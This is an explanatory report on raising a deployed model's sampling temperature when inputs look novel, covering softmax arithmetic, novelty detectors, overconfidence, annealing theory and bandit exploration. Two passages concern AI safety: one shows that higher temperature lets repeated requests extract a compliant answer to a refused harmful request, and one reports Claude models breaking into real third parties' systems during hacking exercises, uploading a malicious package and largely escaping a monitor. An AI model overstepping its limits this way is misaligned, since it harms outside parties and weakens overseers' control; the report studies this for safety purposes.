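# Is it safe for deployed AI models to raise output randomness under novel conditions?

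## What the proposal is and how temperature works

A deployed AI model, meaning one that people already use for real work, will eventually receive inputs unlike the data it learned from. It may then put nearly all its probability on one wrong output and produce much the same output each time someone asks. One proposed remedy is to make the model's choices more random in such situations, usually by raising a setting called temperature, which gives it some chance of doing something else. Versions of this idea developed separately in text generation, speech recognition and game playing.

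### The proposal as a loop

The strategy starts with a trigger, a signal that conditions are novel. When the trigger fires, the system raises its randomness and then produces a word, a whole answer or a move in some environment. It may or may not receive feedback about the result. Afterwards, the randomness returns to its ordinary level.

Whether raising randomness helps depends largely on feedback. A program that retries a failed transcription can test the second attempt before anyone reads it, and a game-playing agent receives its score. A chatbot that sends one answer to one person often gets no sign of whether the answer was right. Its loop amounts to a single draw from a wider set of possibilities, and if the randomness then falls because a timer ran out, the system returns after one attempt to the behaviour that caused the trouble.

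The idea takes three forms. A text sampler can raise the temperature for individual words the model is uncertain about. *Control the Temperature* (Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) tests one sampler that adjusts temperature word by word. A program can retry at a higher temperature after an output fails a check, as the speech recogniser Whisper does. An agent in an unfamiliar environment can explore by taking actions it does not currently judge best, in order to learn or to reach other situations.

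Google once recommended a manual version of the retry. Google Cloud's *Experiment with parameter values*, a guide to the Gemini 1.0 and 1.5 models, advised developers to try a higher temperature if a reply was too generic, too short or a stock fallback. In this version, a person's dissatisfaction triggers the retry. The guide doesn't distinguish between fallback replies that are glitches and those given for a good reason.

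### From scores to probabilities

A language model builds text out of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which may hold 100,000 of them. The scores can be any numbers, negative ones included. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature. The software divides every score by T, takes the exponential of each result, and divides each exponential by their sum to get probabilities that add up to one. It then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and starts again.

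At T = 1 the formula leaves the model's learned distribution alone. Values above 1 flatten the distribution and values below 1 sharpen it. As T approaches zero the highest-scoring token takes all the probability, and sampling turns into greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. (Nobody can divide by zero, so software treats a setting of 0 as an instruction to take the top token.)

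*The temperature parameter* (2026), a teaching page by University of New Mexico faculty fellows, traces the term "temperature" to the Boltzmann distribution in physics, which describes how a system spreads over its energy states as it heats up. According to the page, the term probably entered machine learning through early reinforcement learning, where researchers used the same softmax to choose actions. The arithmetic below therefore also applies to agents, with actions in place of tokens. A higher T makes an agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, more random in the same way.

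It helps to rewrite the formula in terms of probabilities. Let pᵢ be the probability of token i at T = 1. Then exp(zᵢ) equals pᵢ times a constant that is the same for every token. Raising both sides to the power 1/T gives exp(zᵢ/T) on the left and pᵢ^(1/T) times another shared constant on the right. The constant cancels when the software divides by the total, which leaves:

pᵢ(T) = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

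A temperature of 2 therefore takes the square root of each probability, while a temperature of 0.5 squares it, and the results are then rescaled to sum to 1. Suppose a model has only three candidate tokens, with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. Their square roots are about 0.949, 0.300 and 0.100, which sum to 1.349. Dividing each square root by that sum gives the bottom row of the table.

| Temperature | Token A | Token B | Token C | Entropy (nats) |
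|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 (greedy) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.77 |

The last column gives the entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, which measures how spread out a distribution is. It is measured in nats because the formula uses the natural logarithm. Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain. With three tokens, its maximum is ln 3, about 1.10, which occurs when all three are equally likely.

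Going from T = 1 to T = 2, token A loses about a fifth of its probability, while token B's probability grows by a factor of about two and a half and token C's by a factor of more than seven. Doubling the temperature reduces the ratio between any two probabilities to its square root, so A goes from 90 times as likely as C to about 9.5 times as likely. This is awkward under novel conditions, because the option the model ranked last always gets the largest proportional boost, whether or not it has any merit.

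Temperature never changes the ranking of the tokens. Token A is the most likely at every temperature, so if C is the right answer, the model will pick it about 7% of the time at T = 2. The University of New Mexico fellows similarly write that temperature does not change what a model knows. When they asked their model three times for an unconventional cat name at T = 0.2, it gave variations on "Sir Whiskerflame" each time. At T = 1.4, it also produced "SpaghettiOs" and "Zorblax". They cite a 2024 study by Peeperkorn and colleagues, in which higher temperature was associated with slightly more original text and, more strongly, with less coherent text.

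### Long tails and long answers

An example with only three tokens understates the effect. Suppose the top token has probability 0.90 and 10,000 other tokens share the remaining 0.10 equally. At T = 2, the top token's share drops to about 3%. Each of the other tokens is still very improbable, but together they hold about 97%. Real distributions have less even tails, but raising the temperature still shifts probability toward them. This is why samplers usually add truncation, which removes the least probable tokens before the draw. Troshin and colleagues describe three common kinds: top-k, top-p and min-p. Top-k keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability passes a threshold. Min-p drops any token whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's.

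The order in which truncation and temperature are applied also matters. With top-p at 0.95, truncating the T = 1 row removes token C, because A and B add up to 0.99, but truncating the T = 2 row keeps C, because A and B add up to only 0.93. A designer who expects truncation to limit the effect of a temperature increase has to check which step comes first.

The length of an answer also matters, because an answer consists of hundreds of draws, some more important than others. Suppose a calculation has twenty positions where only the top token is correct, each top token has probability 0.99 against a single rival, and the model can't repair a mistake later. Greedy decoding gets all twenty right, and sampling at T = 1 does so about 82% of the time. At T = 2, the probability of the correct token at each position falls to about 0.91, so the model gets all twenty right only about 15% of the time.

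High entropy at a given position can mean either that many continuations are acceptable or that the model doesn't know the answer, though. A model naming a character in a story may spread its probability over hundreds of acceptable names, and extra randomness suits that task. It has no obvious benefit when the model is multiplying two large numbers and spreads its probability over many possible products because it doesn't know the right one. Troshin and colleagues note that this lack of knowledge, called epistemic uncertainty, is hard to distinguish from harmless variety by the shape of the distribution alone.

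### Novel conditions

Novel conditions, which researchers also call out-of-distribution, are inputs or environments that differ from those in a model's training. For example, a tenant might write in Welsh about a broken boiler to a housing office's chatbot whose underlying model was trained almost entirely on English text. The message is ordinary to the tenant and novel only relative to the training data. It is also only partly novel, since that data would include many mentions of broken boilers and perhaps a little Welsh.

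The University of New Mexico fellows infer that raising the temperature may simply make text less fluent in a thinly represented language like this tenant's, because the model's probabilities there rest on sparse data. They say that direct evidence is limited. Sparse data also makes the model's most probable token more likely than usual to be wrong, which is a reason to try others. But the others come from the same poorly informed ranking, so there is less reason to expect a good one near the top.

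### What "safe" has to cover

Someone who asks whether added randomness is safe may be worried about any of three harms, which differ enough to need separate treatment.

One possible result of sampling a less likely token is a wrong answer. Troshin and colleagues give an example in which a model calculates what a girl spent on sports gear. With greedy decoding, it writes that the cleats cost 20 dollars and reaches the correct total of 115. When the sampler picks 30 instead, the total comes out as 105. Such errors can be easy to miss. The University of New Mexico fellows asked a model for the origin of the Japanese name Kannon, and it gave the correct derivation at every temperature they tried, but one answer at T = 1.4 wrote the Sanskrit name in characters from the wrong script. This was one error in a handful of outputs, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur.

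Another harm is a lost refusal, in which a model that would normally decline a harmful request happens to sample a compliant opening and continues from it. Accuracy tests do not detect this harm, because a correct, fluent answer passes them even when the developer wanted the model to refuse.

The third is an irreversible action, whose effects nobody can reasonably undo, such as deleting the only copy of a file or sending a payment to a stranger. Sampling a better output afterward does not help. Developers of commercial agents already use this distinction. For example, the sample instructions in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* let an agent proceed by itself on a user's task except where actions are "clearly destructive or irreversible".

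Better average performance does not show that raising the temperature is safe. Suppose a higher temperature lifts an agent's success rate from 80% to 83% over 10,000 tasks, but also raises the number of tasks in which it erases a customer's records from zero to two. The agent succeeds at 300 more tasks, yet the operator may still be right to reject the change, because erasing records is far more serious than formatting a table badly, and the success rate counts each as one failure.

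Raising the temperature also makes refusals less reliable, and a user seeking a harmful answer can ask repeatedly and needs only one success. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request with probability 0.99 at T = 1, and the first token determines whether it refuses. A user who asks ten times at T = 1 has about a 10% chance of getting at least one compliant answer. At T = 2, the refusal probability drops to about 0.91, and the chance of at least one compliant answer in ten attempts rises to about 62%.

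An average score also depends on the questions in the test set. Most test sets at least roughly resemble the training data, but the proposal raises randomness when the input does not. A good score on familiar questions is therefore weak evidence about how the model will perform on inputs that trigger the increase.

### Who can still set the temperature

By late 2026 the leading commercial providers had largely taken control of temperature away from users of their newest models. OpenAI instructs developers to remove temperature and top-p from their requests unless the reasoning effort, which governs how much a model works through a problem before it answers, is set to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer "none", so their users cannot choose a temperature. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do offer it, so developers can still set the temperature of these models if they switch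 reasoning off. In its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, Anthropic instructs developers to omit temperature, top-p and top-k altogether, and some values return an error.

Google (2026) deprecated the same three parameters for its Gemini models on 21 July 2026, and the migration checklist in Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* includes deleting them. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026), Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore custom values. A retry program that tried to raise the temperature on one of these models would receive no error message, and the model would sample from the same distribution as before.

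So on most of these models, customers can no longer use temperature to implement the word-by-word or retry version of the proposal, although the provider still can. People who run openly available models on their own machines keep full control over sampling. Troshin and colleagues built their sampler into the software that serves a Llama model, and the University of New Mexico fellows ran their examples on a local copy of Qwen3. An agent can explore without the temperature setting, because the surrounding program can pick at random among the available actions, whichever model proposed them.

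## How a system decides that conditions are novel

A trigger computes a score for each input or output. When the score reaches a set threshold, the software treats conditions as novel and raises the temperature. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) defines novelty detection the same way, as a function that returns 1 if the score reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. Most of the difficulty is in finding a good score.

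Researchers usually evaluate a novelty score by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen novel input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

This is easy to measure for image classifiers, because a researcher can train a network on one collection of photographs and test it on another. What counts as novel for a language model is unclear, as *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) notes, because training sets are vast and often secret. Many studies of language models therefore measure how well a score separates wrong answers from right ones, and the language-model figures below are of this kind. They are only a rough guide to novelty, because models also get familiar questions wrong.

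### Token probabilities

The score that takes the least computation is the entropy of the next-token distribution, since the model has already computed the probabilities and the entropy requires little more. It gives one number per token, which suits a sampler that adjusts temperature at each token. Another option is to average the log probabilities of the chosen tokens over a finished output. Whisper uses this average as one of its signals for a retry.

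Averaging log probabilities can hide low confidence in an important token. Suppose a model writes a 50-token sentence about a payment, giving probability 0.99 to 49 of the tokens and 0.40 to a digit in the amount. The average log probability is about −0.028, the same as if every token had probability 0.97. That average indicates high confidence, even though the digit is more likely wrong than right by the model's own estimate.

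Customers of a commercial model may not be able to compute entropy. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, requested the five most probable candidates for each token, but GPT-5.4 returned only one. Token probabilities can work well where they are available. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, built a score from the mean and maximum token entropy of a single output. Across eight question-answering benchmarks and ten models, its performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of methods that generate several outputs per question.

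### Semantic entropy

A model that is sure of a fact may still be unsure how to phrase it, and token entropy mixes the two. Semantic entropy removes most of the effect of phrasing. The software samples several answers to the same question, groups the ones that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy over the groups:

SE = −Σₖ p(Cₖ) ln p(Cₖ)

Here p(Cₖ) is the share of answers in group k. Suppose someone asks what year a bridge opened, and out of ten answers six give 1932, three give 1930 and one gives 1928. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the semantic entropy is about 0.90 nats. If all ten gave 1932, even in different words, the entropy would be zero. This method requires the system to generate ten answers instead of one and then compare them.

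*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) compares several scores on the same questions. The AUROC figures below are for Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model. The probe in the last row is a small classifier that estimates semantic entropy from the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers.

| | TriviaQA (general knowledge) | BioASQ (biomedicine) | MedicalQA |
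|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers correct | 64% | 48% | 22% |
| Log probability of the answer | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Probe on activations | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.63 |

Semantic entropy has a large lead on general knowledge questions but no lead on the medical questions, where this model is least accurate. Other tests are less favourable. On the benchmark in *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy alone scored 0.595, while a detector that combined it with 30 other features scored 0.825. Pawar and colleagues measured scores between 0.48 and 0.62 for semantic entropy with GPT-5.4 on seven datasets.

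One reason for the low figures is that semantic entropy is zero whenever all the answers fall into one group, even if they are all wrong. In Pawar and colleagues' tests, this happened with 39% to 99% of the questions the models got wrong, depending on the dataset. This was partly because the software grouped answers by the numerical similarity of their text, so two answers that differed in a single digit could count as the same. A variant that keeps degrees of similarity instead of sorting answers into groups raised the AUROC for GPT-5.4 from 0.49 to 0.75 on a set of financial summaries. It reached only 0.47 with the older GPT-4.1-mini, so a trigger that works for one model may not work for another.

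### Ensembles and trained detectors

An ensemble measures uncertainty by how much several models trained for the same task disagree. Each model receives the same input, and a common score is the entropy of their averaged prediction minus the average of their separate entropies. Suppose two models choose between A and B. If one gives A 90% and the other gives B 90%, the averaged prediction is 50/50, with an entropy of 0.69. Each model's own entropy is 0.33, so the score is about 0.37. If both models give 50/50, the score is zero. An ensemble can therefore distinguish models that favor different options from models that all rate two options as equally good, which next-token entropy can't do. ExpGen, a game-playing method, explores when the models in its ensemble disagree.

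The operator has to train and run every member of the ensemble, which takes a lot of compute for large models. Members trained on the same data may also make the same mistake, so they agree and the disagreement score stays low. Evidential models need only one network, trained to output its own uncertainty, but *probly* (2026) found them among the worst methods at telling ImageNet photographs, which the network was trained on, from other kinds of images.

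Other detectors use the input or the activations. *AP-OOD* (2026) proposes one for text, and gives the example of a cooking recipe sent to a model trained to summarise news. An agent can measure how far its present situation is from those it has met before, which is how Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) model unfamiliarity in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. A probe on activations adds almost no computation to an answer, but its designer needs access to the model's internals and usually labelled examples.

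A probe is itself a trained model, so it is also less reliable on novel inputs. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that simple probes and more elaborate detectors both performed near chance outside their training data. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026), a probe scored 0.943 on prepared texts in matched pairs and 0.477 on text that the model generated itself.

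### Confident and wrong

Any trigger based on a model's uncertainty will fail to activate when the model is confident but wrong on a novel input, which is the case that raising randomness is supposed to fix.

In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for confident errors in models of 7 to 27 billion parameters. They selected questions that a model consistently answered correctly, then changed the prompt slightly, for instance by adding an introduction from a child with a school project. Some answers became wrong, and between 10% and 40% of those wrong answers had a certainty above the threshold that best separated wrong answers from right ones. They found confident errors whether they measured certainty by token probability, by the gap between the top two tokens or by semantic entropy.

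Developers can also ask a model how confident it is, but newer models are often overconfident. *MSQA* (2026) tested models on culturally unfamiliar questions and found that most were right 20% to 50% of the time when they reported confidence above 90%. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol reported about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the clean version of the test and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

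Open mathematical conjectures are a good test of a model's stated confidence, because the model can't have memorised a published solution. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) asked a model for its chance of resolving each of 87 conjectures in geometric analysis. The model's average estimate was 62%, but it resolved only nine, about 10%. Its confidence still helped predict which conjectures it would resolve, with an AUROC of 0.71. It resolved 5% of those it rated at 50% to 59% and three of the eight it rated at 80% to 89%. A designer could therefore use stated confidence as a score, but would have to set the threshold from measured results and not take the percentages literally.

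### Several good answers

High entropy can also occur when nothing is wrong. If a question has N equally good answers and the model has learned them all, each gets probability 1/N and the entropy is ln N. Such a model can have an entropy of 0.69 when asked to name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War, and 2.30 when asked to name a desert animal, with ten to choose from.

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tests how well uncertainty scores pick out wrong answers when a question has more than one good answer. Its dataset has 539 questions in three versions: one with a single correct answer, one with several, and one too vague to answer without clarification. The researchers ran 16 uncertainty scores on five models and graded each score on a scale where 0 means it discarded answers at random and 1 means it discarded the wrong ones first. Semantic entropy's average grade fell from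 0.59 on single-answer questions to 0.43 on questions with several good answers, and mean token entropy's fell from 0.59 to 0.41. All 16 average grades fell, although a few scores did slightly better on two of the smaller models.

Vague questions had the opposite effect. They made the models' uncertainty look low when it should have been high, because the models almost never asked for clarification and instead settled on one reading and answered it consistently. In a smaller test on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, the scores also got worse when questions had several answers or were vague.

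*From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) recommends a clarifying question or no answer in cases of ambiguity, and hedging, tools or a better model in cases of missing knowledge. Making outputs more random doesn't address either problem.

### Most alarms can be false

Novel inputs may also be rare, in which case most of even a good detector's alarms can be false. Suppose 1% of inputs are novel, and the detector catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of familiar inputs. Out of 10,000 inputs, it would flag 90 of the 100 novel ones and 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones, so about 15% of its 585 alarms would be real.

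A yes-or-no detector with these error rates has an AUROC of 0.925, better than nearly every figure above. Even if its false-alarm rate were cut to 1% without missing any more novel inputs, it would still raise more false alarms than real ones, 99 against 90. This is why *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) recommends also reporting the area under the precision-recall curve when novel inputs are rare, since it reflects the share of alarms that are real.

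Under the proposal, each of the 495 false alarms is an ordinary request answered at a higher temperature than it needed. Triggers that check every token raise more false alarms, since a 5% false-alarm rate per token gives about 15 in a 300-token answer. A larger share of alarms are real when novel inputs are common. If a company launches its chatbot in a new country and 20% of the inputs are novel, about 82% of the same detector's alarms are real.

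### What networks do far from their data

There is evidence that many networks become more hedged on unfamiliar inputs, although the worry so far has been overconfidence. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested image and text networks on eight datasets. As inputs became less like the training data, the outputs drifted toward a constant close to what the researchers call the optimal constant solution, the best single prediction for a network that can't see its input. For a classifier trained on 60% cats and 40% dogs, that would be a 60/40 split.

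They trace the drift to the way signals pass through a network. Each layer multiplies the incoming signal by learned weights and adds learned constants. An unfamiliar input overlaps less with the patterns that the weights respond to, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer until the constants dominate the output. On their own, the constants produce something close to the optimal constant solution. Exceptions include adversarial inputs, which someone has altered to fool the network.

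Language models also have a default, but finetuning, the later stage of training on example responses, can set it. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, showed this with Llama 2 7B. On unfamiliar multiple-choice questions, the model's answers drifted toward the distribution of correct letters in the unfamiliar finetuning examples, whether that was an even spread over A to D or half B and half C. On short-answer questions, labelling the unfamiliar examples "I don't know" taught the model to say so.

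Rewards had a similar effect. In one experiment, a right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3, so a random guess among four options scored an average of −1.75. The model learned to guess on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also lost 3 points, and to abstain when abstaining had no penalty.

A higher temperature doesn't change the even spread over four letters, because temperature leaves equal probabilities equal. It gives A and D a little more probability in the half-B, half-C default. But if the model has no information about the question and each letter is equally likely to be right, a random draw is right 25% of the time whatever the distribution.

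Raising the temperature does harm when a model is cautious by default. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 90% to "I don't know" and 1% to each of ten guesses, and samples each answer as a single choice. At a temperature of 2, the probability of "I don't know" falls to 49%. The developer trained the model to be careful with unfamiliar questions, but each time the trigger correctly detects one, it removes about half of that caution.

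### When temperature changes its own trigger

Raising the temperature raises entropy, so a carelessly designed entropy trigger can keep setting itself off. Suppose a rule doubles the temperature whenever entropy exceeds 0.3 nats, and the model starts with the distribution from the earlier table, with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. Its entropy is 0.36, so the rule raises the temperature to 2. If the model's scores are the same at the next step, entropy is now 0.77, and the rule raises the temperature to 4, which brings entropy to 1.00. The trigger never switches off, even though the input hasn't changed.

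Computing entropy from the scores before dividing them by T removes the direct loop but leaves a slower one. Each sampled token becomes part of the text that the model reads next, so an odd word drawn at high temperature can make the following words harder to predict, which raises even the entropy computed this way.

Semantic entropy also depends on temperature, because the software has to sample the answers at some temperature. Pawar and colleagues varied the temperature for a classifier that combines semantic and token signals. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, the classifier's average AUROC rose from 0.63 at T = 0.5 to 0.71 at T = 1.2. On AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, it fell from 0.70 to 0.46 over the same range. A system that uses such a signal should sample the answers it needs for detection at a fixed temperature, chosen by testing, and keep them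 separate from the answer it sends.

### Evidence seen and discounted

A model can also have good evidence that its situation has changed and carry on anyway. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models broke into real third parties' systems during hacking exercises. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected.

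In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software repository. Anthropic later took each piece of output the model had received and showed them one at a time to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly treated the evidence as real in its written reasoning for about 1% of its actions. For an internal research model in another incident, the figures were 66% and 31%.

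One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, which said the environment was simulated, and about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning. A trigger that relied on the running model's own account of its conditions would likewise have missed most of these actions.

Anthropic found no single root cause for the biased reasoning. It thinks that leaving out some alignment training probably contributed, and it did not report sampling temperature as a cause. Its replays give some idea of what fresh random draws would have achieved. The research model had stopped its attack after recognising a real company's name, but when Anthropic reran it from that point for up to ten actions, the model backed off in only 5.5% of the replays. When Anthropic began the model's reasoning with a statement that the environment was real, the model backed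 off every time.

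## What annealing theory does and does not promise

Simulated annealing is a search method that uses a high temperature to escape poor solutions, then lowers it to settle on a good one. Its convergence theorem relies on several conditions that ordinary text sampling lacks, most importantly a test that can reject bad changes, so the theorem does not by itself justify raising randomness when a model is stuck.

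### The Metropolis rule

The method began in physics. Metropolis, Rosenbluth and colleagues (1953), in *Equation of State Calculations by Fast Computing Machines*, wanted to compute the properties of a substance made of many interacting particles at a given temperature. Scattering the particles at random was impractical, because almost every random arrangement of tightly packed particles has such high energy that it would hardly ever occur in nature. They started from a regular lattice instead and applied the following steps to one particle after another:

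1. Move the particle a small random distance.
2. Calculate the change in energy, ΔE.
3. If the energy falls, keep the move.
4. If the energy rises, keep the move with probability exp(−ΔE/kT), where k is a physical constant. Otherwise put the particle back and count the old arrangement again.

Metropolis and colleagues proved that after many moves, arrangements turn up with probability proportional to exp(−E/kT). This is the softmax formula with negative energy in place of a token's score. It takes longer to reach these probabilities if the moves are too large, because the program rejects most of them, or too small, because the arrangement barely changes. With the size they chose, the program rejected about half.

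Kirkpatrick, Gelatt and Vecchi (1983), in *Optimization by Simulated Annealing*, replaced energy with cost. One of their problems was dividing a computer's circuits between two chips. The cost was the number of signals that had to cross between the chips, plus a penalty if one chip held many more circuits than the other. Their program "melts" the arrangement at a high temperature, then cools it in stages until it stops changing. It has to run long enough at each temperature to reach a steady state.

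A program that accepts only improvements stops at the first arrangement that no single move can improve, even if a much better one exists. If escaping requires a move that worsens the objective by 3, simulated annealing accepts that move with probability exp(−3/0.5), or about 0.0025, at T = 0.5, and about 0.135 at T = 1.5 (omitting the constant k). It therefore needs about 400 attempts on average at the lower temperature and about 7 at the higher one.

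Heat also makes good solutions easier to leave. If the best arrangement sits behind a barrier of 5, then at T = 0.5 it is about 55 times as hard to leave as the trap, but at T = 1.5 only about 4 times. A hot search escapes traps quickly but doesn't stay anywhere for long, so it has to cool to be useful. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare a program that accepts only improvements with a molten material cooled so fast that it forms a flawed crystal or a glass. In slow cooling, the broad features of the solution settle at high temperatures and the details at low ones.

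### Hajek's theorem

How slow does the cooling have to be? The answer depends on how deep the traps are. Hajek (1985), in *A Tutorial Survey of Theory and Applications of Simulated Annealing*, defines the depth of a trap as the smallest rise in cost that the search must accept on its way to something better. Let d\* be the depth of the deepest trap that isn't itself a best solution. The theorem in Hajek's *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing* (1988) concerns schedules of the form

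T(t) = c / log(1 + t)

where t is the number of steps so far. The probability that the search is at a best solution tends to 1 if and only if c is at least d\*.

The chance of escaping from the deepest trap at step t is roughly exp(−d\*/T), which under this schedule equals (1 + t)^(−d\*/c). Summed over all steps, these chances are infinite if c is at least d\* and finite if c is smaller. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis explain in their review, *Simulated Annealing*, that an infinite sum means the search escapes infinitely many times, however rarely. If the sum is finite, the escapes eventually stop, and the search may stay in the trap forever.

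This schedule cools slowly. With c = 3, the temperature is about 0.43 after a thousand steps and 0.22 after a million. It reaches 0.1 when log(1 + t) equals 30, which takes about 10^13 steps. A program that makes a million moves per second would need about four months. A language model that tried one complete answer per second would need more than 300,000 years.

Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis point out that this kind of analysis can't show that annealing is better than checking every possible solution, because the constants in the bounds are often much larger than the number of solutions. They also found no convincing theoretical argument for lowering the temperature over time rather than keeping it fixed.

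In practice, people cool much faster than the guarantee requires, so it no longer applies. They often multiply the temperature by a fixed factor at each step. The results that Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis review are mixed. For dividing a network into two parts, annealing was at best about 5% better than traditional algorithms given the same computing time. For finding the shortest route through a set of cities, it did better than repeated runs of simple improvement methods but consistently worse than a specialised algorithm.

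Hajek gives an example in which annealing has a clear advantage. The problem consists of many independent parts, each of which can get stuck in a poor state. One alternative is to start from a random arrangement, accept only improvements until none are left, and then start again. If each of 20 parts has an even chance of ending up right, only about one start in a million gets them all right. Annealing can repair one part while mostly keeping the rest, so its expected time grows far more slowly with the number of parts. A model that redraws its whole answer at a higher temperature doesn't have this advantage.

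### Reheating after the problem changes

The theorem assumes that the cost function stays the same and the temperature never rises. A model facing novel conditions is closer to a search that has already cooled when its cost function changes. Suppose the temperature is 0.1 and the old solution is now a local minimum of depth 3. Escaping it would take on the order of exp(30), or 10^13, attempts. Raising the temperature to 1.5 would reduce that to about 7 attempts.

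There is a good reason to reheat when the problem changes. Hajek's theorem holds from any starting point, so it applies again to the new problem once the temperature begins to fall. But it requires the same slow cooling as before and does not guarantee the quality of the first few states after reheating. A chatbot that raises its temperature for a single reply sends the user one of those early states.

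The closest evidence that a burst of variation can help after a change comes from genetic algorithms. These programs keep a population of candidate solutions, copy and recombine the better ones, and make random changes called mutations. A population that has settled on one solution has little variety, so it may fail to adapt when the best solution changes. In 1990 Helen Cobb proposed triggered hypermutation, which temporarily raises the mutation rate when performance drops.

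Cobb and Grefenstette (1993), in *Genetic Algorithms for Tracking Changing Environments*, tested this with populations of 100 candidates searching for the highest point in a landscape of hills. When the running average of the best scores over five generations fell, the program raised the mutation rate from 0.001 to a preset level.

Hypermutation with a preset level of 0.2 followed slowly moving hills about as well as a standard algorithm with a constant mutation rate of 0.1. When the highest hill jumped to a new place every 20 generations, hypermutation needed a level of 0.4, and its results varied more than the standard algorithm's. The trigger helped in quiet periods, when the mutation rate stayed low and the average candidate stayed good, though it sometimes fired when nothing had changed. A rival method, which replaced 5% to 10% of the population with random newcomers each generation,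 did best on a landscape that switched back and forth between two sets of hills.

Triggered hypermutation, which raises an evolutionary program's mutation rate when its measured score falls, closely resembles the proposal. But the program also scores every candidate and favours the better ones when it makes the next generation, and a chatbot usually has no such score. The trigger also fails when a better solution appears elsewhere while the current one stays as good as it was, because the score doesn't fall and so the mutation rate doesn't rise.

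### Temperature schedules in bandit problems

Adjusting temperature can work poorly even when every choice earns a score. In a multi-armed bandit problem, a program repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, that give random rewards, and tries to maximize its total reward. Boltzmann exploration picks an arm with the softmax formula, using each arm's average reward so far as its score. In *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right*, Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2017) showed that natural ways of lowering the temperature T can go wrong in two directions.

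If the temperature falls too slowly, the program keeps choosing bad arms after it has enough data to identify them. For example, if two arms differ by 0.1 in average reward, a program with exact estimates of both averages still picks the worse arm 27% of the time at T = 0.1.

If the temperature falls too quickly, the program may stop trying the best arm after some bad luck. Suppose one arm always pays 0.5, a better one pays 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing, and the temperature follows T = 1/(3 log t). If the better arm paid nothing every time the program tried it in the first 100 rounds, the chance that the program ever tries it again is at most 20%. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues found a schedule that avoids cooling either too quickly or too slowly by holding the temperature constant for a while first. To set it, the designer has to know the number of rounds and how much better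 the best arm is than the others, which are usually unknown.

The underlying flaw is that Boltzmann exploration does not account for how uncertain each average is. An arm tried once without reward gets the same probability as an arm tried a thousand times without reward. To fix this, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues add separate random noise to each arm's average, scaled by 1/√N, where N is the number of times the program has tried that arm. The program then picks the arm with the highest total. An arm with 4 tries gets noise five times as large as one with 100.

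*MaxInfoRL* (2024), a paper on exploration in reinforcement learning, calls Boltzmann exploration "undirected". Raising a language model's temperature is also undirected, because it has the same effect regardless of why a token has a low score. One token may score low because it rarely appeared in similar contexts in training, and another because the training data contained plenty of evidence against it. If their scores are equal, a higher temperature raises their probabilities by the same amount.

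### What text sampling lacks

The table compares Kirkpatrick and colleagues' chip problem with a language model that writes one reply in the ordinary way.

| What annealing uses | Dividing circuits between chips | Sampling one reply |
|---|---|---|
| A cost for every state | Signals that cross between chips, plus imbalance | Only the model's own probability |
| Free, reversible trial moves | The program can move a circuit back | Each token stays once the model has drawn it |
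| An acceptance test | The Metropolis rule | None |
| Many steps | Enough at each temperature to reach a steady state | One draw per position |
| Slow cooling | Gradual stages | A sudden drop when the trigger switches off |

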